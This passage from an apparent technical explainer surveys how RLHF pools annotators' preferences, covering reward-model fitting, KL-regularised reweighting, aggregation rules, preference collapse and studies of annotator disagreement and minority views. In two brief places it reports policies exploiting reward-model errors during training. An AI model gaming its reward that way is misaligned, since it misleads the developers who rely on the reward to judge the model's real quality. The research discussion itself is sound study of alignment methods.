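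A better algorithm can't solve this problem from the comparisons alone. The proof uses two replies and two populations, each divided into equal halves. Everyone values the first reply at 0. In the first population, half the people value the second reply at 3 and the other half at −1, for an average of 1. In the second population, those values are 1 and −3, for an average of −1. Each reply wins half the comparisons in both populations, so any algorithm that uses only the comparisons has to give the same ranking for both, although the correct rankings are opposite.

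That proof assumes people always choose the reply they value more. Random choices that follow the Luce rule do reflect how strong preferences are, but Halpern explains that pooling them still hides the average preference. Suppose nine people choose A over B 60% of the time, and a tenth chooses A only 1% of the time. The pooled rate for A is 54.1%, so the reward model ranks A higher. If the gap between each person's scores for A and B measures how much they care, B scores higher on average, because the tenth person's gap of −4.60 outweighs the other nine gaps of 0.41.

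Siththaranjan and colleagues interpret the reward model's score for a reply as its Borda count, which is its average percentile position across people's individual rankings. Someone's favourite reply counts the same whether they like it slightly or depend on it. In the grant example this ignores an urgent need, but they note that it can also be a safeguard, since a system that maximised average benefit could serve a few people with extreme preferences. They propose having the reward model output a distribution of scores for each reply, which would show where people's preferences conflict.

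Researchers are still studying how much average benefit the usual method loses. Halpern reports a worst-case analysis in which the best achievable average benefit exceeds the Borda winner's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to how sharply people's choices track their preferences. The analysis assumes that training has no penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that RLHF can come close to the best possible average benefit if the replies in the training data have the same distribution as the model's replies before RLHF. When the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the difference is extreme. The Pell Grant result is therefore possible, but neither analysis shows that it is typical.

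### Mixing annotators and mixing distributions

Simulations by Dumoulin and colleagues show that the two-step process can lead a language model to produce outputs that none of the annotators like. The first simulation had two imaginary coffee drinkers, one who liked iced coffee and one who liked it hot. For each comparison, a program picked one drinker at random, presented two cups at different temperatures and recorded the choice without the drinker's identity. The hot-coffee drinker made three fifths of the choices. A model trained on the combined choices as though they came from one person produced mostly lukewarm coffee, which neither drinker liked.

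The drinkers disagree about almost any two temperatures between their favourites, so their pooled choices in that range split almost evenly and the scores differ little. Both dislike temperatures far outside the range, so those score badly. A reward model that gives each temperature one score therefore rates the whole range fairly highly, although each drinker strongly prefers one end of it.

In Dumoulin and colleagues' earlier simulation, the network could learn two separate peaks because both belonged to one person. Let p₁ and p₂ be the drinkers' own distributions over temperatures, with weights w₁ and w₂. When two people take turns, the chance that temperature A beats temperature B is

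w₁ p₁(A)/(p₁(A) + p₁(B)) + w₂ p₂(A)/(p₂(A) + p₂(B)).

For one person with the mixed distribution m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂, it is

m(A)/(m(A) + m(B)).

The first formula restricts each distribution to the pair and then averages, while the second averages first and then restricts. In the running example, they give 42.3% and 66.7%.

Dumoulin and colleagues repeated the comparison with text. They trained one language model on sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and another on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, and used the two as artificial annotators. They adjusted each sentence's probability for its length so that the Luce rule would not automatically favour short sentences. A third model, trained on sentences of all lengths below 50 tokens, supplied 32,768 pairs to compare.

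In one dataset, a randomly chosen annotator judged each pair. In the other, a single artificial annotator judged every pair using the average of the two annotator models' distributions. After training on the first dataset, the third model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator model did. After training on the second, it wrote mostly short and long ones.

Both experiments use artificial annotators who differ along a single dimension, with an obvious compromise in the middle. Real replies differ in many ways at once, and some disagreements have no middle option. The sentence experiment does show that the effect can carry over from a reward formula to a trained language model, at least when the conflict is this simple. Dumoulin and colleagues also fitted the coffee data with a model that assumed two annotators. This model recovered both preferences without data on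 who had made each choice, but the same approach failed on the sentences.

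## How training against the reward sharpens or flattens the answers

Training the policy on the reward model's scores can change the spread of answers much more than fitting the reward model did. In the running example, the shares implied by the fitted scores have 1.57 bits of entropy, but a policy trained on the same scores can have less than half a bit.

### The reweighting formula

The policy that best balances average reward against the KL penalty is

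π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the total of the numerator over all replies. Training therefore starts from the reference model's probability for each reply and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward.

The proof needs only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative, as Dymetman (2026) shows in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this for the reward in the training objective, then for any policy π,

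(average reward) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. Physicists call π* the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists derived it in the 2000s. According to Dymetman, researchers who train language models largely rediscovered it.

The effect of β is easiest to see in the odds between two replies:

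π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β).

A one-point lead in reward multiplies a reply's odds by 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. If the only two possible replies are equally likely under the reference model, and 70% of annotators' choices favour the first, the policy gives that reply a probability of 70% at β = 1, 99.98% at β = 0.1 and 60% at β = 2. With a uniform reference model, values of β below 1 sharpen the annotators' pooled opinion and values above 1 flatten it.

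Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Training the reward model on majority labels widens the gaps between scores, which makes the policy sharper even if β stays the same.

### Averaging separate rewards

Suppose each annotator i had a separate reward rᵢ. Trained on that reward alone, the policy would be πᵢ = π_ref × e^(rᵢ/β) / Zᵢ. The geometric pool of these policies, with weights that sum to one, is proportional to

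π₁^w₁ × … × πₙ^wₙ ∝ π_ref × e^((w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ)/β).

The right-hand side is the policy that results from training on the weighted average of the rewards. So for every β, averaging the rewards and training once gives exactly the geometric pool of the policies that would result from training on each annotator's reward separately.

The reference model can also be a pool of several models. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that penalising a policy for its weighted average divergence from several reference models gives the same solution as penalising it for its divergence from their geometric pool.

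These results require a separate reward for each annotator. The usual pipeline fits a single reward to all annotators, and that reward isn't the average of the separate ones, so it would be wrong to conclude that standard RLHF performs geometric pooling.

### From the lowest reward to the highest

Averaging is only one way to combine separate rewards. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, study a family of rules with one adjustable parameter, α:

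combined reward = (1/α) × log(average of e^(αrᵢ) over annotators).

The formula is undefined at α = 0, so the rule there is its limit, the ordinary average. At α = 1 the rule is the log-mean-exp, which averages e^(rᵢ) and then takes the logarithm. As α falls towards −∞, the rule approaches the minimum, where each reply gets the score from the annotator who likes it least. As α rises towards +∞, it approaches the maximum.

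Each rule corresponds to a way of pooling probabilities. If every annotator's reward is the logarithm of their probability, then at β = 1 with a uniform reference model, the running example gives these results:

| α | Combined reward | Matching pool | "It depends" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum | Lowest probability, rescaled | 0.91 |
| −1 | | Harmonic mean, rescaled | 0.84 |
| 0 | Average | Geometric pool | 0.53 |
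| 1 | Log-mean-exp | Linear pool | 0.20 |
| +∞ | Maximum | Highest probability, rescaled | 0.11 |

Park and colleagues present a proof that combining rewards and pooling probabilities are equivalent for every α. They assume that annotators choose by the Luce rule, extended to more than two replies, and that their rewards share a common lower bound. The shared lower bound is enough only at α = 0. The proof also sets every annotator's normalising constant, the sum of e^(rᵢ) over the replies, to the same value, which a shared lower bound doesn't guarantee.

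The linear pool and the log-mean-exp can give different probabilities even when every annotator's lowest reward is 0. Suppose one annotator gives two replies rewards of 0 and ln 9, which correspond to probabilities of 10% and 90%, and another gives both replies 0, which corresponds to 50% each. The linear pool gives the second reply 70%. The log-mean-exp averages the exponentiated rewards, which gives 1 for the first reply and 5 for the second, so the second reply gets 5/6, or 83%. Using log probabilities as rewards removes the difference, because every normalising constant is then 1.

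Adding a constant to one person's rewards causes the same issue. Raising all of annotator 1's rewards by two points changes none of that person's choices, since only differences between scores affect a comparison. It raises every average reward by one point, so the geometric pool stays at (0.235, 0.529, 0.235). But in the log-mean-exp, it multiplies annotator 1's weight by e², or about 7.4, which moves the result from (0.40, 0.20, 0.40) to (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). A developer who wants linear pooling therefore has to set each annotator's zero point by convention, because comparison data don't determine it.

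Park and colleagues support this family of rules with six axioms from social choice theory, one of which favours more equal distributions of reward. The rules satisfy that axiom only when α is negative. When α is positive, they favour inequality. At α = 1, for example, two people with rewards of 0 and 2 produce a combined reward of 1.43, while two people with rewards of 1 each produce 1. This preference for inequality is why linear pooling protects a minority's favourite reply.

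Aggregation rules close to taking the minimum are also easy to manipulate. In Park and colleagues' example, one annotator splits two replies 60–40 and all the others split them 20–80. Taking the lowest probability for each reply and rescaling gives 33–67. If the first annotator instead reports about 87–13, the result is 60–40, the split that annotator wanted. Park and colleagues propose charging annotators for the effect their reports have on others. This would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but it would be an unusual way to treat paid workers.

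### Uncertain rewards

A similar formula appears in work on reward models that are unsure of their scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, ask what single number should replace an uncertain reward r during training. Their cautious answer is

−β × log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where the average is over the possible values of r. This is the rule from Park and colleagues' family with α = −1/β. It approaches the mean when β is large and the minimum when β is small. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so at β = 0.1 a variance of 0.5 lowers the score by 2.5 points. Hahami and colleagues derive the formula by imagining an adversary who shifts probability towards low rewards but pays a penalty for doing so. They use the same β for this penalty and for the policy's, but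 only for simplicity.

The optimistic version, with both minus signs removed, has α = 1/β. Substituting this value into the reweighting formula gives a mixture of the policies that each possible reward would have produced on its own, with each policy weighted by its own Z.

Hahami and colleagues are concerned with estimation uncertainty, where caution makes sense. If several reward models disagree about an unusual reply, a high score from one of them may be an error that the policy would learn to exploit. But applying the cautious rule to annotators with different values would penalise replies for being controversial, and at small β it would give each person something close to a veto.

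### Which reply wins, and by how much

The following table compares ways of training a policy in the running example, using log probabilities as the separate rewards and a uniform reference model.

| Training on | "It depends", β = 1 | "It depends", β = 0.1 | Entropy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward fitted to all choices | 0.406 | 0.918 | 0.49 bits |
| Average of separate rewards | 0.529 | 0.999 | 0.01 bits |
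| Log-mean-exp of separate rewards | 0.20 | 0.0005 | 1.01 bits |
| Each reward separately, then mixing the policies | 0.20 | 0.000001 | 1.00 bit |

The aggregation rule determines which reply the trained model favours, and β determines how strongly. The usual single reward and the average both score "it depends" highest by a modest margin, and with a small β the model gives that reply almost every time. The log-mean-exp scores "it depends" lowest, and with a small β the model almost never gives it.

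At β = 0.1, the last two rows both give "yes" and "no" about half each, but the log-mean-exp keeps both answers only because they are exactly tied. Training after pooling amplifies any lead in the pool. If annotator 1 had 55% of the weight, the linear pool would favour "yes" over "no" by 0.439 to 0.361, and training at β = 0.1 would turn that into 88% to 12%. Mixing the separately trained policies would still give 55% to 45%, because training each policy first removes each person's own indecision but keeps the division between people.

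The size of the rewards can also determine which reply wins. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) analyses agents that each train on their own reward while staying close to a geometric mean of the policies they observe. This mean changes every round, and the agents eventually concentrate on the reply with the highest sum of rewards, weighted by each agent's influence. In one example, an agent with a quarter of the influence gives three replies rewards of 6, 0 and 0.3. Two others share the remaining influence equally, and each gives rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5. The first reply wins with a weighted sum of 1.5, against 0.75 for the second. When the agents instead score each reply by how often it would beat the others' current replies, the second one wins, because an agent's score for a reply can't exceed 100%, however strongly it prefers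 that reply.

### Preference collapse

The examples so far have used a uniform reference model, but a real one favours some replies before training begins. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that this distorts the policy even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, training virtually disregards minority preferences.

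Suppose 70% of annotators prefer "no" to "yes", but the reference model gives "yes" odds of nine to one. At β = 1 the trained policy has odds of 9 × 3/7 in favour of "yes", so it answers "yes" 79% of the time. At β = 0.1 the reward outweighs the reference model's bias, and "yes" falls to 0.2%. A β of about 0.28 would match the annotators' 30%, but questions where the reference model had a different bias would need a different β.

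Xiao and colleagues looked for such imbalances in two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they generated two replies and compared the reference model's probabilities for them. One reply usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much less extreme. The researchers suspect length is part of the reason, because a text's probability generally shrinks with each added word.

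An extreme probability ratio between two particular texts is weak evidence that a viewpoint has disappeared, because a model can express the same viewpoint in many wordings. A long reply that says "no" may be millions of times less probable than a short one that says "yes", yet the model could still answer "no" half the time if it spreads that probability over enough different replies.

Xiao and colleagues remove the distortion by replacing the KL penalty with a matching regulariser, which adds −log π(y) to the reward of each reply. The average of this term is the policy's entropy, so training rewards variety directly. The best policy then gives each reply a probability proportional to e^(r(y)), which is the distribution that the reward model implies. They prove that no other regulariser does this for every reward, apart from those that differ only by terms that don't affect the solution.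 The reweighting formula gives the same result when β is 1 and the reference model is uniform.

The plain regulariser treats all texts equally, but nearly every possible string of words is nonsense, which the reward model has not learned to score reliably. One model trained with this regulariser answered a prompt by repeating the word "thank". Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's words are, reached 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 after standard training. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the matching term only to replies whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold and keep the ordinary penalty for the rest.

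The experiments measured success by the divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for two replies and the reward model's preference between them. The conditional version reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 (29%) for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 (41%) for OPT-1.3B. These comparisons use different values of β. For Llama-2-7B at β = 0.1, the best setting reduced the divergence only from 1.53 to 1.33. They also divided the rewards by β before matching, so at β = 0.1 the target was a sharpened version of the reward model's preferences.

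In every setting that Xiao and colleagues report, the trained models' outputs were less varied, with lower entropy than after standard training with the same β. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1 and a middle threshold, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, while the average reply became more than twice as long. They suggest that the threshold concentrates the policy on replies that are already probable under the reference model, and they acknowledge that their test for natural text is somewhat arbitrary.

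Even a matching regulariser that worked perfectly would reproduce the reward model's distribution, which in the running example overstates how often annotators would pick "it depends". The regulariser can undo the sharpening caused by a small β, but not the change caused by combining all the annotators' choices into one score.

### Whether the penalty causes collapse or prevents it

Later papers disagree about how much the KL penalty contributes to collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the goal of maximising average reward and argues that the penalty only counteracts that goal. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing that outcome, which leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further in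 defending the penalty, proving that the best policy under the penalty gives every option some probability if the reference model does. This rules out complete collapse but offers little protection in practice, because even the 0.0005 probability for "it depends" in the table above satisfies the theorem.

GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, instead criticise the penalised objective's target distribution. They show that this target tends to be concentrated when β is small or when several good answers have equal rewards. In the second case, the reweighting formula multiplies the answers' probabilities by the same factor, so training keeps them in the reference model's proportions, as *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) also proves. If the reference model produces one of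 two equally good answers 99 times as often as the other, the trained policy will too. GX-Chen and colleagues change the objective so that its target covers all the high-reward answers evenly, and report improvements in both diversity and performance.

These accounts are compatible because the formula contains both influences. A large β preserves the reference model's biases, and lowering β amplifies differences in reward.

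A real policy can be narrower than the formula predicts, since a neural network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this case for rewards that only mark an answer as valid or invalid. Training then pushes the model toward the achievable policy that diverges least from the ideal one. When β is small, a slightly higher share of valid answers outweighs any loss of the reference model's variety, so a policy that repeats a few safe answers can beat one that covers many.

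Raising β can also reduce accuracy. In experiments with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that a larger β preserved more diverse solutions but lowered the chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct. A program checked those answers, so the drop was a real loss of accuracy. For a contested question such as the one about the minimum wage, however, a lower reward may mean only that the policy agrees less often with the majority of annotators.

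## Evidence on annotator disagreement and lost minority preferences

Until 2024, most public preference datasets either had one annotator per comparison or gave only a combined label, so outsiders couldn't see how often annotators disagreed. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual judgements behind two datasets and studied the pairs of replies on which annotators disagreed.

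In MultiPref, four annotators compared the replies in each of about 10,000 pairs, and could call either reply slightly or significantly better or declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each reply separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference in score as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators preferred different replies and at least one of them had a significant preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

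Agreement was also low as measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

### What annotators disagree about

Researchers have often treated such disagreement as random error. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) put typical agreement between annotators at 60% to 75%, and simulated the disagreement in their experiments by mislabelling a quarter of the comparisons, regardless of what the replies contained.

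Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement in the replies themselves. They drew up a list of ten from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. To check that they applied the list in the same way, three of them classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their agreement was moderate, with a kappa just under 0.6. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
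|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Claims that the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
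| Factual or other errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than three quarters of the disagreements among annotators involve style or the interpretation of the request, and that most reflect individual taste rather than mistakes. In one typical case, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one reply was 356 words long while the other was 53.

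The table is good evidence that the splits aren't random. But replies also differ in length when annotators agree, and the study doesn't include the same tally for those pairs, so we can't tell how much length contributes to a split.

Some of the 39% must also come from people who would answer differently on another day, rather than from lasting disagreement. Suppose four annotators all lean the same way and each picks the favoured reply 80% of the time, as annotator 1 does between "yes" and "it depends". They would still disagree on 59% of pairs (1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴). Ties and the exclusion of slight preferences make the real figure lower.

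Larger panels show more clearly how annotators split. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of replies and 25 ratings of each of 750 single replies. On some pairs, the judgements were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other. The researchers selected open-ended requests with no single right answer, so the results don't show how common such splits are in ordinary use.

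### When several replies are acceptable

A forced choice can also create disagreement where there is little. Two people who would be happy with either reply may click different ones.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge each reply to a prompt separately as acceptable or not. A question about the year of Malaysia's independence, for example, might have two acceptable answers, because Malaya became independent in 1957 but Malaysia, with Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. For each of 107 prompts, three participants judged three replies. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two replies were each approved by two or more participants. Keeping only the most popular reply would discard the other acceptable ones.

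The 79% figure reflects how readily participants accepted replies, and doesn't show that the rejected replies expressed distinct cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of all replies. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved replies. Participants' written reasons are better evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints, because some appealed to local or historical considerations.

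Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model. A reward model could give nearly equal scores to two replies that most people accept. Whether the policy still produces both then depends on how it is trained, above all on β.

### Whether reward models register a split

Zhang and colleagues tested this directly by training Bradley-Terry reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label. They evaluated the models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the reply it scored higher. This measures how decisive the model was, whether or not people agreed with its choice.

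| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Annotators diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Each reply had a strong supporter | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |

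On MultiPref, the models were about as decisive when annotators diverged as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the models were slightly less decisive when annotators diverged.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small score gap predicts that annotators disagree. Their measure equals 1 if the gaps perfectly separate diverging pairs from the rest and 0.5 if they do no better than chance. It was 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with all labels on MultiPref, and between 0.48 and 0.49 on HelpSteer2. Ties may explain why the figures fall below 0.5. The smallest gaps belong to pairs that annotators agreed were equally good, so a method that treats a small gap as a sign of disagreement would flag those pairs first.

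AI judges, which often stand in for annotators, behaved similarly on MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model given a popular evaluation prompt declared a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each reply, for 150 pairs of replies from six datasets. The correlation between their average estimates and the predictions of a widely used reward model was 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several.

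Correlations can mislead here because they tend to fall when there is less variation to predict, and preferences vary less when no reply is plainly wrong. The same caution applies to Jiang and colleagues' finding that six reward models' scores tracked average human ratings less well for replies that divided people. But Padmakumar and colleagues also measured the average size of the error, which doesn't have this problem and was 0.26 for prompts with several correct answers and 0.16 for the others. The main weakness of their study is that the target was three people's guess about a population rather than a count of real preferences.

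### Why the gaps don't shrink on new pairs

The theory predicts that a reward model's gap on a pair will match the pooled comparison rate, so split pairs should have small gaps. The results partly support this. Training on every label instead of only the majority label lowered the average probability across all of MultiPref's held-out pairs from 0.762 to 0.647. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, also found smaller gaps when they trained on the share of votes for each reply. But the gaps shrank on agreed pairs as well as split ones.

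The prediction assumes that the model has seen many labels for the same pair. For a new pair, it has to predict the votes from the text alone. Suppose longer replies win 65% of comparisons overall, and the model has learned only to use length. It will then give the longer reply a 65% chance of winning in every pair, whether the annotators are unanimous or evenly divided. These probabilities would be well calibrated on average, but they wouldn't show which pairs annotators disagree on. More generally, the model can match only the average rate across all the pairs it treats as alike.

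Conflicting labels may push models towards crude cues. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), in early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn irrelevant features such as text format.

How Zhang and colleagues sorted the pairs also matters. They counted a pair as diverging only if at least one annotator marked a significant preference, so its replies probably differ conspicuously. The agreed pairs include some in which everyone found one reply only slightly better. If the gap between a reward model's scores mostly reflects how different the two replies are, diverging pairs will have large gaps and ties small ones. The MultiPref results fit that pattern.

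Four votes also give only a rough estimate of a population's preferences. If 75% of people favour a reply, four annotators will be unanimous 32% of the time. If 90% favour it, at least one of the four will dissent 34% of the time. Some "agreed" pairs are therefore more contested among the population than some "diverging" ones, which blurs any real difference between the groups. The MultiPref comparison also uses only 127 agreed and 178 diverging pairs, so a difference of 0.012 means little.

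Finally, the average in the table can't fall below 50%, because it always uses the probability for the reply the model scored higher. If a model's score gaps on evenly split pairs were pure error, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one point, the average would still be 68%, even though the model had no systematic preference between the replies.

Even given these explanations, using a single score is part of the problem. On the same data, reward models that predict a distribution of scores identify diverging pairs better than chance, so the text contains some clues that the gaps between ordinary models' scores don't reveal.

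The policy is trained on the scores, so the cause of a gap between them doesn't affect it. With a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, training would turn even the smaller gap of 0.663 into a 99.9% probability for the higher-scoring reply, so a small β can almost eliminate the other reply even when all the labels are kept.

Softer labels may have other benefits. Fang and colleagues report that majority labels tended to make probabilities less accurate, although the results varied by dataset and benchmark. In their reinforcement learning experiment, the policy trained on a majority-label reward model soon began to exploit that reward model's errors, and the quality of its replies, as judged by a stronger reward model, fell quickly.

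### Minorities in simulation

An experiment can show that aggregation harms a minority only if it changes the minority's share and holds everything else fixed. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They prompted GPT-4 to play two groups of users with different preferences, trained a single reward model on the combined choices, and measured how often the model predicted each group's choices.

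| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

Accuracy for the minority fell by 28 percentage points, to worse than guessing, while accuracy for the majority rose by only about five. Most of the loss had already occurred when the majority outnumbered the minority two to one. This is expected with pooling, because if two groups hold opposite preferences equally firmly, the pooled rate favours the larger group's choice however small its majority, and increasing that majority only widens the gap.

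The harm to minorities carried over to the trained model. Chakraborty and colleagues trained Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, against these reward models and asked GPT-4 to compare its replies with the original model's from each group's point of view. In one pair of groups, where the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, the trained model won 56% of comparisons for the majority and 45% for the minority, so the minority would have been better off with the original model. The test used only 50 prompts, but minorities did similarly badly in two other pairs.

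They also prove that a policy trained on a single reward must serve a group worse than the group's own policy would. Their lower bound on this gap grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the annotators shrinks.

The paper's alternative, also called MaxMin-RLHF, first sorts annotators into groups without knowing in advance who belongs where. It assigns each person to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats. In the experiments, this soon put every simulated user in the correct group. The method then trains the policy, at each step, on the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. In the example above, the win rates became 58% and 56%.

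This protects the worse-off group, but it doesn't necessarily preserve different answers. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 were the two groups, with log probabilities as rewards and no penalty for diverging from the reference model. Always replying "it depends" gives each a reward of −1.61. Alternating evenly between "yes" and "no" gives each an average of −2.42, so a model optimized this way would reply "it depends" every time.

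An earlier experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues involved preferences that were easier to reconcile. In it, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% preferred short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive but long reviews, whereas MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. A review can be both, so satisfying the minority took little away from the majority. This would not be possible if annotators disagreed about whether a reply should say "yes" or "no".

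Simulated groups are also simpler than real ones. Each artificial annotator follows one instruction consistently, and the researchers choose how many groups there are. Real people belong to many groups at once and often disagree with others in the same group. The experiments show that pooling can erase a minority's preferences under clearly defined conditions, but not how often those conditions occur.

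### Real people

The best-known dataset on differences between real annotators is PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. In it, 1,500 participants from 75 countries judged replies from 21 language models. The dataset records who made each judgement, along with details such as the participant's age, education, religion and region.

PRISM supports comparisons between groups, but only one person judged the replies to each prompt, so it can't show directly that a majority outvoted anyone. The median participant also contributed only 19 comparisons, which is few for learning an individual's preferences.

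More direct evidence comes from a 2021 study by Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and colleagues. According to Chua and colleagues, it found that majority voting can under-represent some sociodemographic groups, and that models trained on the resulting labels can inherit the bias. The earlier arithmetic of panels shows how a group can be under-represented. If a phrase insults only one group, and that group makes up a fifth of annotators, its members will be a majority on only 10% of randomly drawn panels of three and 2% of panels of nine.

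In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) cites further studies in which models mispredicted minority annotators even when they predicted the majority well, and argues from these that models should adapt to each user rather than to an average user.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) examined whose opinions seven openly available reward models favour. Elle took questions from American opinion surveys, had each model score every possible answer, and converted the scores to probabilities using the same exponential formula as the Luce rule. Elle then compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups to find which groups each model resembled most.

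The seven models differed a lot in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and were further from some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. By contrast, Gârbacea summarises earlier audits of language models as finding opinions closer to those of liberal, educated and Western populations.

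Part of Elle's ranking may come from the method. A reward model with small score gaps gives every answer a similar probability, so it will resemble groups whose members are spread across the answers more than groups whose members mostly agree. Groups at the political extremes may well be ones whose members mostly agree. The audit also can't show that aggregation caused the pattern, because the original language model, the choice of annotators and the replies they saw could each produce it.

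### Preferences that never reach the vote

The set of replies annotators choose from may matter as much as the voting. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four replies to everyday requests. The researchers had selected three of the replies to vary along a dimension of values, such as traditional against secular, or economic and physical security against self-expression. They then had 21 language models answer the same requests and used an AI judge to place the answers on the same dimensions.

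People's values varied widely in every country, while the models' English answers clustered at the secular and self-expressive end. The models' range of scores included only 41% of the human participants' scores. When the researchers sampled four replies from a model, as developers do to prepare a comparison, the set contained a reply expressing traditional values only 15% of the time on average. An annotator who would have preferred such a reply usually cannot choose one.

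A second experiment separated this problem from outvoting. The researchers took the prompts and replies from PRISM and had an AI judge choose between them according to a single value, such as traditionalism, so no majority could suppress that preference. Training on these labels still barely moved the models towards the chosen value. When the researchers instead prompted one model to write four replies "that represent diverse values", fine-tuning on the judge's choices did move the models towards the chosen value, and they beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same AI judge provided the labels and scored the results, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution, but the difference between the two sets of replies is large.

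Jiang and colleagues also report that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, both across repeated attempts and across models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that they compared these answers with answers to unrelated prompts and had no human baseline. Any two answers to the same question will look alike by that standard. Zhang, Milli and colleagues did compare models with people, although the people chose among prepared replies while the models wrote freely. Both critics and proponents find that prompting can increase variety, which suggests that models can produce the missing answers but seldom do by default.

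A minority's preference can be lost in the majority label, the fitted score or the policy. It can also be lost before anyone votes, if no comparison records it, and then better pooling can't recover it.

### An outvoted preference or a corrected mistake

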